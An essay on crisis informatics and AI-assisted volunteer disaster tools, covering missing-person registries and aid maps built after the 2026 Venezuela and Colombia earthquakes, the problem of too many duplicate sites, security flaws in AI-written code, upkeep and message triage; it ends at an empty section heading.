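# What crisis informatics teaches about AI-assisted volunteer information tools in disasters

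## Volunteers, information technology and disasters: the background

Crisis informatics is the study of how people and organizations produce, share and use information through technology in emergencies. Much of it concerns people with no official role. After an earthquake or a hurricane, some of them put up lists of the missing, draw maps of the damage, or read thousands of public posts to find calls for help. Researchers call people who do this work digital volunteers, and many of them live far from the disaster. A volunteer information tool is a website, map, registry, bot or alert service that digital volunteers build and run for a disaster.

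Volunteers have built online information tools in disasters since at least 2001. After the September 11 attacks that year, citizens set up wikis (websites that any visitor can edit) to collect information about missing people, according to Reuter and Kaufhold's review of the field, *Crisis Informatics*. Language models, AI systems that read and write text and code, now let one person build in hours what used to take a team days, as volunteers did after the 2026 earthquakes in Venezuela. But many of the problems that researchers recorded with older tools, such as too many sites and stale information, had little to do with how long the code took to write.

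### Who helps, and what happens when everyone does

Disaster sociologists have found over decades of research that most people in emergencies act calmly, rationally and altruistically, contrary to the popular picture in which the public panics, loots or waits for rescue. *Citizen Communications in Crisis* (Palen and Liu, 2007) summarizes this research and describes local people as the real first responders, who give first aid, drive the injured to hospital in their own cars and begin the search. When buildings collapse, local volunteers account for most of the rescues. On September 11, ferry captains and others organized themselves to evacuate people from Manhattan. A Social Science Research Council (SSRC) essay from the Covid pandemic restates the general finding and describes neighborhood groups that used Google Docs and Slack to coordinate running errands and cooking for one another.

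This is true of most people, not all, and it may not hold everywhere, since most of this research covers sudden disasters in the United States. Some people do come to profit. After September 11, vendors in New York sold souvenirs on the promise that part of the money would go to victims' funds, and then gave nothing.

Convergence, the rush of people, goods and information toward a disaster, brings help but also causes congestion. In 1957 the sociologists Fritz and Mathewson gave perhaps the first full account of it, and *Rebel Food…Renegade Supplies* (Kendra and Wachtendorf, 2002) describes their scheme. People move toward the disaster area from outside and toward particular points within it. Five kinds of people converge: residents returning home, anxious relatives, helpers, the curious, and exploiters.

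Kendra and Wachtendorf based their own study on more than 750 hours of observation in New York after the attacks. Doctors, nurses and construction workers brought skills the response could use. Many other volunteers had no skills that were needed that day, but officials still had to identify them, keep track of them and tactfully persuade them to leave. A steakhouse chain set up a barbecue near the site. Some rescue workers welcomed the change in diet, but at a staff meeting a search-and-rescue official condemned the barbecue as disrespectful to the victims. The "rebel food" in the paper's title refers to meals that arrived in this uncontrolled way.

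Information also converges on disasters. In 1957 that meant telephone calls, telegrams and letters, which jammed the lines and overwhelmed the people sorting the mail. Starbird (2012), in *Crowdwork, Crisis and Convergence*, argues that social media greatly enlarged this flow and added new activities, including reporting from the scene and volunteers' sorting of those reports. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, humanitarian agencies complained that they could not turn the mass of posts into anything usable. Members of one volunteer group disputed the charge that volunteers had made the overload worse.

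A volunteer's website adds to everything else converging on a disaster. After Hurricane Katrina struck the US Gulf Coast in 2005, Palen and Liu report, anyone who wanted to search comprehensively had to visit many sites, potentially hundreds. A large shelter in Baton Rouge had eight computers for about 1,000 residents, and many shelter residents in the region had never used a computer before. Each site may have been useful, but together they left displaced families with a lot of searching to do and little access to computers or experience with them.

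### How the field began

The information scientist Chris Hagar coined the term "crisis informatics". Hagar (2012), in *Crisis informatics*, recalls that it first appeared in a 2006 paper about designing a university course on managing information in crises. Hagar wanted to study people, information and technology together, in a subject that mostly sociologists had studied.

Leysia Palen, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado, did much of the field's early research. She and Sophia Liu had done fieldwork after Katrina, and the argument they made in a 2007 paper is still central to the field. US policy had just imposed a command-and-control model on disaster response, a hierarchy in which a designated authority directs people and resources. The model treated the public as victims to serve and gave them no built-in role as participants. Phones and websites were extending what the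 public could do, so Palen and Liu expected that official responders (the government agencies, emergency services and mandated aid organizations in charge of a response) would have to adjust to improvised groups they did not command.

*Crisis Informatics* (Palen and Anderson, 2016), published in *Science*, describes a field that by then combined computing with the social science of disasters. The field's central tenet, in Palen and Anderson's account, is that people use their own information technology creatively to cope with uncertainty. This extends the sociologists' finding about bystanders to people with phones. They also note that social media data are rarely tidy, and they offer their lessons as researchers who "have made every mistake" on the list.

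### What volunteers build

Most volunteer tools do one or more of four jobs. Some are maps, like the online ones that people annotated after Katrina with text and pictures of damage to neighborhoods and single houses. Others filter messages. After the Haiti earthquake, volunteers rewrote other people's Twitter posts in a fixed format that a computer could sort, using the Tweak the Tweet scheme described by Starbird and Stamberger (2010). Registries record who is missing and who is safe. An early one was PeopleFinder, which concerned citizens organized through a wiki after Katrina, according to the publisher IRMA. Matching tools connect needs with supplies. After Katrina, for example, people used websites to offer spare rooms to people without homes.

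A language model can write the code for any of these tools, read incoming messages, write outgoing messages, or answer users' questions. People call all four "using AI", which obscures how mistakes differ from one use to another.

A coding error in a registry's form, such as one that drops the last digit of a phone number, affects every family that fills in the form until somebody fixes it. However, a tester can catch the error before launch, and one fix stops it. People make such errors without AI. *The Technology Crisis in US-based Emergency Management* (LaLone, Toups Dugas and Semaan, 2023) mentions alert software that failed during the 2020 wildfires on the US west coast because of a programmer's error, and other software whose outdated maps led to evacuation alerts where nobody needed to leave. AI-assisted coding, in which a person describes the software and a language model writes most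 or all of it, adds another difficulty because the person in charge may not be able to read the code.

A model that screens incoming messages can misjudge each one in two ways, by raising a false alarm or by missing a real call for help. Suppose 10,000 messages contain 100 real calls for help, and a model flags 150 messages, 75 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of flagged messages that are real calls, is 50 percent. Its recall, the share of real calls that it flags, is 75 percent. Volunteers will soon notice the 75 false alarms because they have to read them, but the 25 missed calls are among 9,850 messages that nobody opens. Starbird gives examples of why the task is hard even for people. A tornado warning that was accurate at 4:30 in the afternoon still contains the word "immediate" when someone reposts it hours later, and a search for news of a cyclone in the Indian Ocean also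 returns thousands of posts about an Iowa football team whose mascot is a cyclone.

Outgoing messages are risky because they reach many people. One wrong shelter address in an alert misleads everyone who acts on it, and the correction will miss some of them. But there is only one text to check, so a person can read it before it goes out.

A chatbot that answers questions removes that person. It writes a separate answer for each user, which usually nobody else sees. An answer that was right at noon may be wrong at three because the shelter has filled up and no one has updated the list. Two neighbors who phrase the same question differently may get different answers and never find out. Testing can estimate how often these problems occur, but it can't check each answer before a user sees it.

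Wang and Kogan (2026), in *PIO Crisis Communication on Social Media Across Agencies*, studied public information officers, the staff who speak for an agency. Participants were generally more comfortable with limited automation for monitoring and review than with automation that writes to the public, apart from routine uses such as after-hours acknowledgments. This preference is understandable, since a bad public message embarrasses the agency, but it is a poor guide to harm. A call for help that a monitoring system misses may do more harm than a clumsy post.

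Palen, Vieweg and Anderson (2010), in *Supporting "Everyday Analysts" in Safety- and Time-Critical Situations*, argue that full accuracy is an impossible standard in a mass emergency, for officials as much as for the public. People make do with information good enough to act on, judging it by its source and by what they can see around them. That seems right, so an AI tool should be compared with the patchy information people would otherwise have. But the argument depends on readers having some clue to where a claim came from. A language model can state that a building has water in its lowest level when nobody has looked, whereas a post saying so, even at second hand, usually goes back to somebody who did.

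### Has the field changed anything?

Researchers disagree about this, some sharply. LaLone, Toups Dugas and Semaan write that after more than 20 years of offering tools to emergency managers, crisis informatics "has yet to achieve any level of success", though they allow that it has helped with analysis after the event. *The Crisis of Designing for Disaster*, by the same three researchers and from the same year, says more bluntly that nearly everything technologists built for responders failed completely and that the rest never saw regular use. This criticism comes partly from within emergency management, since one of the three is an officer in the technology caucus of the emergency managers' professional association.

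LaLone and colleagues draw on a survey of 126 people working in US emergency management. At least 70 percent said they could not maintain the layers of a digital map or share its data without help. On programming questions, between 70 and 90 percent did not know what the task was or were not sure how to do it. About 60 percent could not write a policy for dealing with online volunteer groups without help. Their explanation is partly institutional. US responders work within the Incident Command System, in which everyone has a set task and a single commander, so no one has the job of using a tool that is not part of that system.

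The survey is better evidence for a skills gap than for the failure of a research field. It recruited largely through social media and personal contacts, and it asked people what they could do rather than what had influenced their practice. Its headline also fits poorly with its finding that 60 to 70 percent of respondents generally knew how to set up social media accounts and use them to communicate with the public.

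Reuter and Kaufhold find that emergency services increasingly use social media to tell the public how to stay safe, despite shortages of trained staff and doubts about the reliability of citizens' posts. Hiltz, Kushma and Plotnick (2014) recount a study in which responding organizations could not use citizens' posts, though a second round of the study found "pockets of use". *Are you Ready2Help?*, by Schmidt, Wolbers and colleagues, examines Ready2Help, a platform the Red Cross runs in the Netherlands to organize volunteers. *Engage and Mobilize!* (2025), a survey and interview study covering the United States and Europe, argues that researchers need to revisit their view of officials as reluctant, because a generation comfortable online is joining the agencies.

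The two sides are partly measuring different things. LaLone and colleagues ask whether tools designed by researchers have become part of standard procedure, and few seem to have. The adoption studies mostly count officials using commercial platforms, which they might well have adopted without any research. Agencies also find it much easier to talk to the public than to listen to it. Wang and Kogan found that duties, staffing and the agency's role shaped whether an office's social media work stayed mostly one-way or included sustained listening.

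Palen and Anderson wanted emergency managers to be permissive enough that grassroots solutions could be supported as they emerged and fostered in later disasters. LaLone and colleagues reply that this approach still pursues novelty, and that designers should start from what responders already use, which is largely spreadsheets. Their advice looks sounder for a volunteer whose tool is meant to feed an official response. But a tool that residents use among themselves can do some good even if no official ever opens it, so it should not be judged by official adoption.

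### The evidence

Most studies look at how people used social media in one particular emergency, as Reuter and Kaufhold note. Starbird's dissertation shows the usual methods at their best: analysis of large sets of Twitter messages, interviews with digital volunteers, and a period working inside a volunteer organization. These methods can establish how volunteers divide up a job and where it goes wrong, but not easily what would have happened to the people in the disaster without the volunteers.

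Researchers would need a comparison for that, and controlled trials are rare because earthquakes can't be scheduled and few people would want to withhold a missing-persons registry from half a city. Even simple counts are often lacking. Palen and Liu could not say how many people found housing through the Katrina websites. The SSRC essay calls an accurate accounting of the pandemic groups' impact "effectively impossible", because people settled the details in private messages and phone calls that researchers never see. Palen, Vieweg and Anderson add that it is hard to know how much social media influences people's decisions on the ground.

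Even large message datasets contain only public posts, so they leave out anyone who had no signal, had no account or did not want to publish an address. Palen, quoted in CU Boulder's *Professors address crisis informatics challenges in 'Science' article*, warned against mistaking a large volume of data for a full set of answers.

Some parts of a volunteer tool are easier to test than the whole. Researchers can run a language model on messages from an old flood that people have already labeled, and count what it misses. They can also show volunteers two versions of a warning and ask what they would do. Neither test needs a disaster, so results of this kind are likely to accumulate fastest. They measure how well a component works in calmer conditions than those it is meant for, but not whether anyone got help sooner.

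## Building a tool in hours and keeping it running

Build time is one of the few things people can record about a volunteer tool during a disaster. Several people did so in 2026, after earthquakes of magnitude 7.2 and 7.5 struck northern Venezuela 39 seconds apart on the evening of June 24. They reported build times of about one to four hours. Those figures exclude work done after launch, which was most of the work for the busiest site.

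### The Venezuelan tools

Jorge Bastidas, a Venezuelan programmer who lives in Buenos Aires, was in Bogotá when a friend called him about the earthquakes. He could not reach his family. Half an hour after the shaking, he looked at the chat of a news channel on YouTube and saw that most people were asking about relatives they couldn't find. He decided to build a site where they could post their reports. Desaparecidos Terremoto Venezuela (roughly "Missing, Venezuela Earthquake") went online four and a half hours after the earthquakes, according to *Joven crea software para buscar desaparecidos tras terremotos en Venezuela* (2026), a BBC News Mundo article republished by Teletica.

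Bastidas assigned Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, the roles of several engineers working in parallel. The first version was a form with a database behind it. Relatives entered the missing person's name and photo, the date and place of last contact, and their own name and phone number. In *AI powers citizen-led disaster relief from afar for Venezuela*, an article for the news site Rest of World, Fernández and Hernández quote Bastidas's estimate that building it without Claude would have taken him about 24 hours of nonstop work instead of three.

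Programmers can be badly wrong about how much time AI saves them. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) gave 16 programmers real tasks in software they knew well and allowed AI on a random selection of the tasks. The programmers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but they took 19 percent longer with it. Conditions in Bastidas's case were much more favorable to AI. His model was more than a year newer, he was starting from nothing, and programmers have built forms backed by databases many thousands of times. But he also had a team of six, so his case can't show how much faster AI made a single programmer.

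AI made writing the code faster, but people still designed the tool. The design mattered because users did not have to register or download an app, and the pages loaded quickly on poor connections. People also had to spread the word. In the early hours of June 25, Bastidas sent the link to friends and acquaintances, and one of them shared it on social media.

Samuel Mariña, a Venezuelan developer in California, built Ayuda en Camino ("Help on the Way") in four hours using Replit, a service for making and hosting software with AI. This account comes from the technology site Silicon Canals and is at least partly second-hand. The tool matched people who had medicine, blankets or transport with people who needed them, and an assistant on WhatsApp answered users whose connection was too weak to load the site. AI shortened the coding and, through the assistant, some of the work of answering users.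 But a matching site is useless until enough people who can offer help and enough people who need it have heard of it, and someone still has to deliver the supplies.

An AI engineering company and a religious organization launched Somos Acompañamiento, which combined reports of missing people with hospitals' lists of survivors and the injured. A language model can turn a photographed list into database entries in seconds, but a hospital first has to write the list while under severe strain and agree to share it. That is probably why a partner with local contacts was useful.

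Marianne Díaz Hernández, a digital security expert in Santiago, took about an hour to build terremotove.com, a site for reporting damage. She used Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool, together with KoboToolbox, a free system for forms and surveys that many aid organizations already used. AI only partly explains the speed, because the form system had existed for years. By the time she published the site, at least three similar ones were online.

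Elías Haig, a Venezuelan student in the United States, also started as soon as he heard that his parents were safe. He expected fake reports, so he designed his page to compile confirmed ones from public sources, with some AI features. On June 25, the day after the earthquakes, he took it down and passed his reports to other people's larger sites. Global Voices' *Citizens lead relief efforts after major twin quakes in Venezuela* (2026) quotes him: "I will do whatever adds value, not obstruct anything." AI may have made it easier for him to take the page down, because a site that took a few hours to build is easier to give up than one that a team has worked on for a week.

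None of these builders could fix the network. The earthquakes damaged a submarine fiber-optic cable and mobile towers, and power cuts worsened the disruption, according to a passage from Rest of World that Human Progress reprinted. Caracas Chronicles' *How Technology Is Helping Venezuelans To Deal with the Disaster* cites the monitoring group NetBlocks as reporting that internet connectivity was still below normal a day later. Developers in Miami, San Francisco, Chile and Argentina could work at full speed while some of the people they were building for could not open a web page.

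### An aid map in Colombia

A magnitude 7.4 earthquake in Colombia in August 2026 cut off water, electricity or phone signal for more than 1.5 million people. In Pereira, a city near the epicenter, residents opened donation points in homes, churches, gyms and at least one brewery. Some points had food but no water, and others had water but no clothes. Sebastián Mejía, who ran three points in his coffee shops, messaged a friend, the technology entrepreneur Felipe Restrepo Lebrun, to ask about building an app.

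The internet was so patchy that the message didn't arrive until the next day. Within two hours of reading it, Restrepo Lebrun had used two paid Claude Code accounts to build a working map of donation points. He had delivered food as a volunteer firefighter after an earthquake in 1999, but he now has severe arthritis in his ankles, and coding let him help while sitting down.

The Star's *After the earthquake, they used AI to mobilise aid*, a republished New York Times article, also describes two brothers, Miguel and Juan Camilo Sierra, who had tried to make a similar site with AI but lacked the technical skill to launch it. To turn code that runs on a laptop into a public website, someone has to rent a server, connect it to a web address, put the database where the pages can reach it, and work out what is wrong when a blank screen appears. Newer tools do more of this on their own, but the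 brothers still got stuck at this stage in August 2026.

The brothers turned out to be good at promoting Restrepo Lebrun's map on social media, and three days after the earthquake it listed 100 donation points in 25 cities and towns. The site was renamed alluda.online because people outside Pereira wanted it too, and it later let donation points list their stock and residents ask for goods or offer a car. Blanca Salazar, who had lost her house, used it with her granddaughter's help to request a tent, bedding and food to share with her neighbors.

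AI replaced most of a development team in Pereira, but the map still depended on people to tell others about it, keep it current and help those who could not use it alone. It also depended on people to check users' posts, and there were too few checkers to do much against fraud.

### Was coding ever the main obstacle?

Volunteers built disaster websites quickly long before language models. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, a programmer emailed every developer he had worked with. In a few hours, he and ten others built a lost-and-found site for missing relatives, which was online less than a day after the earthquake. It soon held more than 6,000 entries because the group had also written a program that copied records from a Red Cross site.

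If "a few hours" means three, those eleven people worked 33 hours in total. That is close to Bastidas's guess of 24 hours for one person without AI, which makes the guess more believable. The Haitian site took about as long to build as the Venezuelan one but needed eleven programmers who would all answer an email on the same day, which suggests that AI's saving is in the number of people needed.

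The numbers were far larger in Turkey. *Using Machine Learning to Aid Survivors and Race through Time* (Noyan and Dirik, 2023) describes how programmers opened a group on the chat service Discord a few hours after the earthquakes of February 2023 to build afetharita, a "disaster map" for rescue teams and volunteers. Survivors were posting screenshots of messages with their addresses and what they needed, so the volunteers trained their own AI models to read the images and pick out the addresses. At first there was much confusion about who would do what.

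This was harder to program than a form and a database. A general language model can now read an address in a screenshot without special training, so AI would save the Turkish volunteers far more work than it saved anyone building a simple registry. Having fewer people write the code might also reduce confusion, but volunteers would still have to decide which addresses to trust and who would pass them to the rescuers.

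In 2017, Sketch City, a Houston volunteer group in the network of the American nonprofit Code for America, built websites for Hurricane Harvey that showed which shelters were open and what each needed. The software was fairly simple, with maps that drew on shared spreadsheets. Volunteers had to contact shelters again and again to keep the spreadsheets accurate. When Hurricane Irma reached Florida about two weeks later, others adapted the code, but they couldn't use the Houston data.

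Older evidence suggests that making tools easy to build does not make them useful. *Mapping the Maps* (2012), an analysis for the media-development organization Internews, covered more than 12,000 maps made with Crowdmap, a free service that let anyone set up a reporting map within minutes without coding. More than 90% of the maps had fewer than ten reports. Many were probably tests that nobody meant to use, so the figure overstates the failures. Still, if coding had been the obstacle, removing it should have produced more maps with reports on them.

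A lack of coding skill can prevent a tool from being built at all. Most people do not have ten programmers to email, and most of the US emergency managers whom LaLone and colleagues surveyed could not program with any confidence. A small town that no developer has thought about can face the same barrier.

The 21 hours that Bastidas thinks he saved are 29 percent of the first 72 hours, the period in which rescuers usually consider themselves likely to find survivors. But the saving counts in full only if nobody else would have put up a registry in the meantime, and somebody would have. *Ciudadanos activan portales para búsqueda y registro de personas* (2026), an article in the Caracas newspaper CiudadCCS, lists three citizen sites created within 24 hours of the earthquakes.

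The need to write code kept many individuals from building anything. But in a large, widely publicized disaster, it seldom left the affected people without a site, because some team nearly always built one within a day or two. AI makes that first site available some hours sooner, but it may have a larger effect on how many sites follow.

### Too many sites

Within two days of the Venezuelan earthquakes, people looking for relatives could choose among Desaparecidos Terremoto Venezuela, Venezuela te Busca ("Venezuela Is Looking for You") and others. The news agency AP found one registry listing 51,000 missing people and another listing 24,000. A journalist wrote in Columbia Journalism Review that the response had no coordination or central registry, and that the only lists were "vibe-coded", meaning built with AI-assisted coding. The government announced its own missing-persons site that weekend,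 in competition with one the opposition ran, according to ThePrint.

Suppose a mother is looking for her son, and a nurse who has found him unconscious wants to tell someone. Each picks one registry at random from k equally popular ones. Whichever one the mother picks, the nurse has a 1/k chance of picking the same one. That chance falls from 100 percent with one registry to 50 percent with two and 25 percent with four. With four registries, the mother hears nothing three times out of four, even if every registry works perfectly.

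Real sites are not equally popular, which raises the chance of meeting. That chance is the sum of the squares of the sites' shares of users. If one site attracts 70 percent of users and three others attract 10 percent each, the chance is 0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01, or 52 percent, about double the chance with four equally popular sites. A journalist or celebrity who sends everyone to the biggest registry may therefore do more good than a programmer who improves the fourth biggest.

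The mother can also post on more than one site. If she fills in all four forms, the nurse will find her wherever the nurse looks. If the mother uses two sites and the nurse one, the chance that the nurse finds her is 50 percent, and if both use two it is 83 percent. People do post on several sites, but this uses up time, battery and signal when they have little of any, and it fills the registries with duplicate reports.

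A new site can help if it reaches people the others miss, perhaps because it works on WhatsApp or in an Indigenous language. Suppose half of all searchers and half of all finders use a registry, and each picks one of four equally popular ones. The chance that a given searcher and finder both use a registry and pick the same one is 0.5 × 0.5 × 1/4, a little over 6 percent. A fifth equally popular registry cuts that to 5 percent unless it brings in new people. To offset that drop, it would have to raise participation on both sides from 50 to about 56 percent. A site that does something new might manage that, but a fifth copy of the same form probably would not.

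Builders rarely have full information when they make this choice. Díaz Hernández learned of similar sites only when hers was ready, and a one-hour build leaves little time for others to appear. Searching first takes minutes, but on the first evening there may be nothing to find because everybody is building at once. Closing a site later, as Haig did, is therefore more realistic than a rule against starting one. Going from four equal sites to three raises the chance that two people who need each other's posts choose the same site from 25 to 33 percent, and forwarding the closed site's reports means that families who had already posted there lose nothing.

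#### How sites can share records

Instead of closing, separate sites can stay online and exchange records if they describe missing people in the same way. One site may have one box for a full name and another two, and one may write June 7 as 7/6 and another as 6/7. A shared data format removes these differences. Volunteers wrote one, the People Finder Interchange Format, after Hurricane Katrina. Google's Person Finder, which went online within days of the Haiti earthquake, used it.

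The format gives each record an identifier that includes the name of the site where the record began. Without it, copying soon creates duplicates. If site A copies a report of a missing man from site B, and site B then copies everything from site A, site B now lists him twice. With the identifier, site B's software can recognize the copy as its own report. Later news about a person goes into separate dated notes that refer to the identifier, so every site that holds the man's record can receive a note that he is alive in a hospital.

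Even partial sharing helps considerably. By the calculation above, if three of four equal sites exchange records, they act as one site with a 75 percent share, and the chance of meeting rises from 25 percent to 62.5 percent (0.75² + 0.25²). If the fourth joins, it rises to 100 percent.

Sites can go further and merge their databases so that they all show the same records. A correction then appears everywhere at once, whereas sites that swap files every hour may be up to an hour behind. But one failure then takes down all the sites, and one group holds everyone's personal data.

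Language models make the technical part much easier. A model can read two sites' records and write a program that converts one into the other, which used to take a tedious evening. Bastidas's team offered an API, a way for other people's software to request data automatically. Partners used it to share data with organizations such as the United Nations, according to an AI-written summary published by Revkin, a journalist who interviewed Bastidas a week after the earthquakes. But software cannot make two owners trust each other, and it's hard to imagine the government and the opposition in Caracas merging their lists. In October, almost four months after the earthquakes, Teletica's article still gave totals for two independent platforms that differed by nearly 12,000 people.

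### Crowds, jokers and attackers

Desaparecidos Terremoto Venezuela had about 800,000 users on its busiest day, June 25. The site went down, and Bastidas had to replace all of its infrastructure. On average, about nine people arrived every second that day. If each opened ten pages, and the busiest hour had three times the average traffic, the server had to answer around 280 requests a second during that hour, many of them for photographs. A site that searches its whole database for each request may stop responding under that load, but one that keeps ready-made copies of its most popular pages can often manage on modest equipment.

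In Colombia, alluda.online briefly collapsed after 23,000 visits. Even if they all came on one day, that is about one visit every four seconds, which ordinary web hosting can normally handle. Unless the visits came in a sudden burst, a low limit in the hosting plan or a slow piece of code is a likelier cause than demand alone. Builders can look for such problems before launch by running a program that imitates thousands of visitors. A language model can write that program in a few minutes, but somebody has to think to ask for it, and most people working at two in the morning while families wait would probably just publish.

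On June 26 people began filing joke missing-person reports for Nicolás Maduro, the former president, and other politicians, and some uploaded nude photographs. Bastidas restricted what users could enter, blocked certain patterns of names and added a moderation panel. He also added a button for reporting bad entries, which many visitors used. Silicon Canals reports that the site later came under cyberattack and that the team strengthened its defenses. The summary of Revkin's interview mentions firewalls and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to distinguish people from automated programs.

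Volunteers also had to remove duplicates and check entries, which soon took far more time than the coding. By October the site had received 82,610 reports. If a volunteer spent just five minutes on each, that would come to almost 6,900 hours, more than three years of full-time work. The 21 hours that AI saved Bastidas at the start are about 0.3% of that. AI could save far more time by taking over some of the checking, but volunteers would need to know how often it would delete a real person's report as a duplicate or a joke.

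Bastidas told Revkin that the team was making everything open source, so anyone may copy and change the code. If a model can write a new registry in three hours, the form itself has little value. The features the team added after something went wrong are worth passing on to the next disaster, because a builder who has never run a registry will not know to ask for a block on joke names.

### Security flaws in AI-written code

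A website can work well for every visitor and still let someone steal private data. For example, a missing-person registry might show each person's name and photo but hide the phone number of the relative who filed the report. A carelessly written program may send the whole record to each visitor's browser and only leave the number off the screen. Nobody using the page normally would notice, but anyone who opens the browser's developer tools can read the number, and a simple script can collect all of them overnight.

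Such flaws were common when Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) tested code written by language models. In *BaxBench*, they asked models for 392 server programs, which handle a website's data and logins, and then attacked the results. The best model produced a working program 62 percent of the time. Across the models, the researchers could break into about half of the working programs. The second figure is more worrying for volunteers, because a program that plainly fails will not reach the public.

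Veracode, which sells tools for finding security flaws, tested more than 100 models on 80 small coding tasks for its *2025 GenAI Code Security Report*. Each task could be completed safely or in a known unsafe way. The models' code had a security flaw in 45 percent of cases, and newer and larger models did little better than older and smaller ones. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao et al., 2025) used a more realistic test, in which AI agents added features to existing software. One agent's solutions worked 61 percent of the time, but only 10.5 percent were secure.

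Finished products had the same problem. In spring 2025 two programmers, one of them an employee of Replit, scanned 1,645 apps made with its rival Lovable, which builds websites from written descriptions. They found that 170 let outsiders read users' data, usually because the database had no rule about who could read which rows. These apps let a visitor's browser query the database directly, so without such a rule anyone can read everything. That rate, about one in ten, is far below the rates in the laboratory tests, though the scan looked for only one kind of flaw.

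It is hard to say how much of this still held in the summer of 2026. Models had become much better at programming by then, especially at finding flaws, so the 2025 rates are probably too high for the newer ones. The Venezuelan builders also included a digital security expert, which most overnight projects can't expect to have. And the tests mostly leave out the relevant comparison with code that tired volunteers write by hand in a night, which also has flaws.

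Still, AI changes who runs sites full of addresses and photographs. Before, a person who could put a database online usually had at least some idea of how people break into one. Now the builder may have no such idea, and attackers can use the better models too. One precaution is to have a model attack the site before launch, then fix the weaknesses it finds. It is even better to collect less information, for example by leaving phone numbers off the form, because attackers can't steal data the site doesn't hold.

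### After the first weeks

Volunteer sites are busiest when people are most eager to help. A month later, students have exams, employers want their programmers back, and the disaster gets less news coverage. A volunteer who leaves may be the only person who knows the server password, or may have been paying for the server with their own credit card.

*Working and Sustaining the Virtual "Disaster Desk"* (Starbird and Palen, 2013) examines a group that did last. Humanity Road is an online volunteer organization that helps people find out how to stay safe and get aid after disasters. The study followed it as it grew from an improvised group into a formal nonprofit. Its members had no shared office and organized and carried out the work online.

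Each disaster brought Humanity Road a rush of new volunteers just when its experienced members had the least time to train them, and most of the newcomers did not stay. The group had to keep changing how it organized its work so that a small core could absorb each rush and still be there for the next one. Becoming a nonprofit also gave it an existence separate from its founders. An organization can own a web address, take donations and sign an agreement with an agency, and it can keep doing so after any one volunteer leaves.

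Very little of that is programming. A language model could help with some of it, for instance by writing instructions for newcomers or explaining old code to a new maintainer. Such explanations would be particularly useful if the first maintainer never read the code either. But somebody has to keep working between disasters, and the study is largely about how hard it is to keep such people. It covers one organization that survived, so it can't show how many others tried the same things and shut down.

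A university can also host a tool permanently. George Mason University's *Digging out from disaster by digging into data* (2026) describes Citizen-Helper, a platform launched in 2016 that uses social media and citizens' reports to identify needs after a disaster. It began with research funding from the US National Science Foundation. In 2026 the team chose to adapt the platform for the recovery in Venezuela rather than join the crowded emergency response. "Showing up without the right capabilities during the response phase can be counterproductive," said Purohit, one of its members. Recovery attracts fewer volunteers and lasts much longer, so a ten-year-old platform with paid staff may well be more useful during recovery than in the first week.

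Sites without such a home often stop being updated. If the site also disappears, people at least know to look elsewhere. A site that stays up without updates is worse, because a list of donation points looks the same whether someone checked it this morning or months ago. Suppose that each day, one in ten of the entries that are still correct goes out of date as points close, move or run out of stock. Then 90 percent of the list is right after one day, 48 percent after a week and about 4 percent after a month. Someone who has walked across a damaged city to a closed donation point will reasonably doubt the next list, even if it is correct.

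Builders can guard against this on the first day, while they still have the energy. Each entry can show when someone last confirmed it, and the software can remove it if nobody confirms it again within, say, 48 hours, so an abandoned list eventually empties. This will also remove some open donation points whose volunteers were too busy to confirm them, so the limit should be longer for entries that change slowly, such as missing-person reports. Later versions of the People Finder Interchange Format let each record carry its own expiry date, which sites that copied the record can also follow.

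Bastidas's team committed in July to keeping its site online for roughly three months, and it was still counting reports in late October. A stated end date is useful even if the team later extends it, because families and aid groups can plan around it and volunteers know what they have signed up for. When a site closes, its owner can pass the reports to one that is staying open, as Haig did, and leave a dated notice saying where they went. Keeping the web address for a few more years costs little. If the owner lets it lapse, a stranger can buy it and put up a fake registry at an address that thousands of families have saved.

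## Turning messages from the public into usable reports

Suppose a woman in a damaged city texts a volunteer service: "40 of us behind the church in Diquini, no water since Tuesday, two babies sick." A driver with a water truck could act on that, but the message is one of 10,000 that arrived the same day. Volunteers or software have to find it, work out which church she means and send the location to a driver.

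The work usually takes eight steps: collecting messages, discarding irrelevant ones, sorting the rest by need, extracting places and details, translating, removing duplicates, ranking by urgency and mapping. The order varies. For example, translation has to come early if the people sorting the messages don't speak the language. Errors accumulate across the steps, so if each step handles 90 percent of messages correctly and the errors are unrelated, only about 43 percent of messages get through all eight intact.

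### From a text message to a point on a map

Collection puts the messages people send or post into one list, with times and senders. Most messages sent to a dedicated phone number are meant for it. A keyword search of public posts reaches more people but misses some of the most urgent messages, because someone on a roof may write "it's up to the second floor, hurry" and never mention a flood. An ordinary text message doesn't include the sender's location.

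The relevance filter passes on only the messages from that list that somebody could use. Its worst error is discarding a real call for help. Sometimes the service creates the irrelevant traffic. In Haiti in 2010, health advice was sent out for a time from the same number that received calls for help. People replied to the advice, and volunteers needed hours to clear the backlog.

Sorting by need attaches a label such as "water" or "medical" so that the right people see the message. The woman in Diquini needs both, but many systems allow only one label per message. *Detecting Actionable Requests and Offers on Social Media During Crises Using LLMs* (Zguir, Ofli and Imran, 2025) uses a scheme that allows several, covering supplies, actions and emergency personnel. Labels can also confuse the volunteers who apply them. One label in Haiti meant that an aid agency was handing out food at a location,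 but volunteers often used it for people asking for food. Anyone who trusted those reports would have sent hungry people to places where others were also asking for food.

Next, someone has to turn "behind the church in Diquini" into coordinates. Place names repeat, and people use nicknames, such as "Okap" for the Haitian city of Cap-Haïtien. Software that can't find the right church may offer another with a similar name, and a wrong point on a map looks just as precise as a right one. Translation errors are also hard to spot for someone reading only the English, because a wrong translation can still be fluent.

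Removing duplicates takes judgment. If one person sends the same text five times, those messages should become a single report, but five people reporting the same fire is evidence that the fire is real. In Haiti, messages came from three phone numbers in one hard-to-reach district at about the same time, all saying that no aid had arrived. The World Food Programme later delivered aid to about 2,500 people there. Software that deleted two of those messages as duplicates would have removed good evidence for the third.

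Ranking determines which message someone reads first. Wording is a poor guide to urgency, because a nurse may describe a dying patient calmly. The right order also changes with time, since a request for water sent on Tuesday is more urgent by Thursday unless water has arrived.

A map shows clusters and gaps that are hard to see in a list. Ushahidi, the mapping software that volunteers used in Haiti, required coordinates for every report, which could lead a hurried volunteer to guess a location or drop the message. A public map also shows strangers where vulnerable people are, and a request for water stays on it after the water has been delivered unless somebody removes it.

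### Haiti's 4636 service

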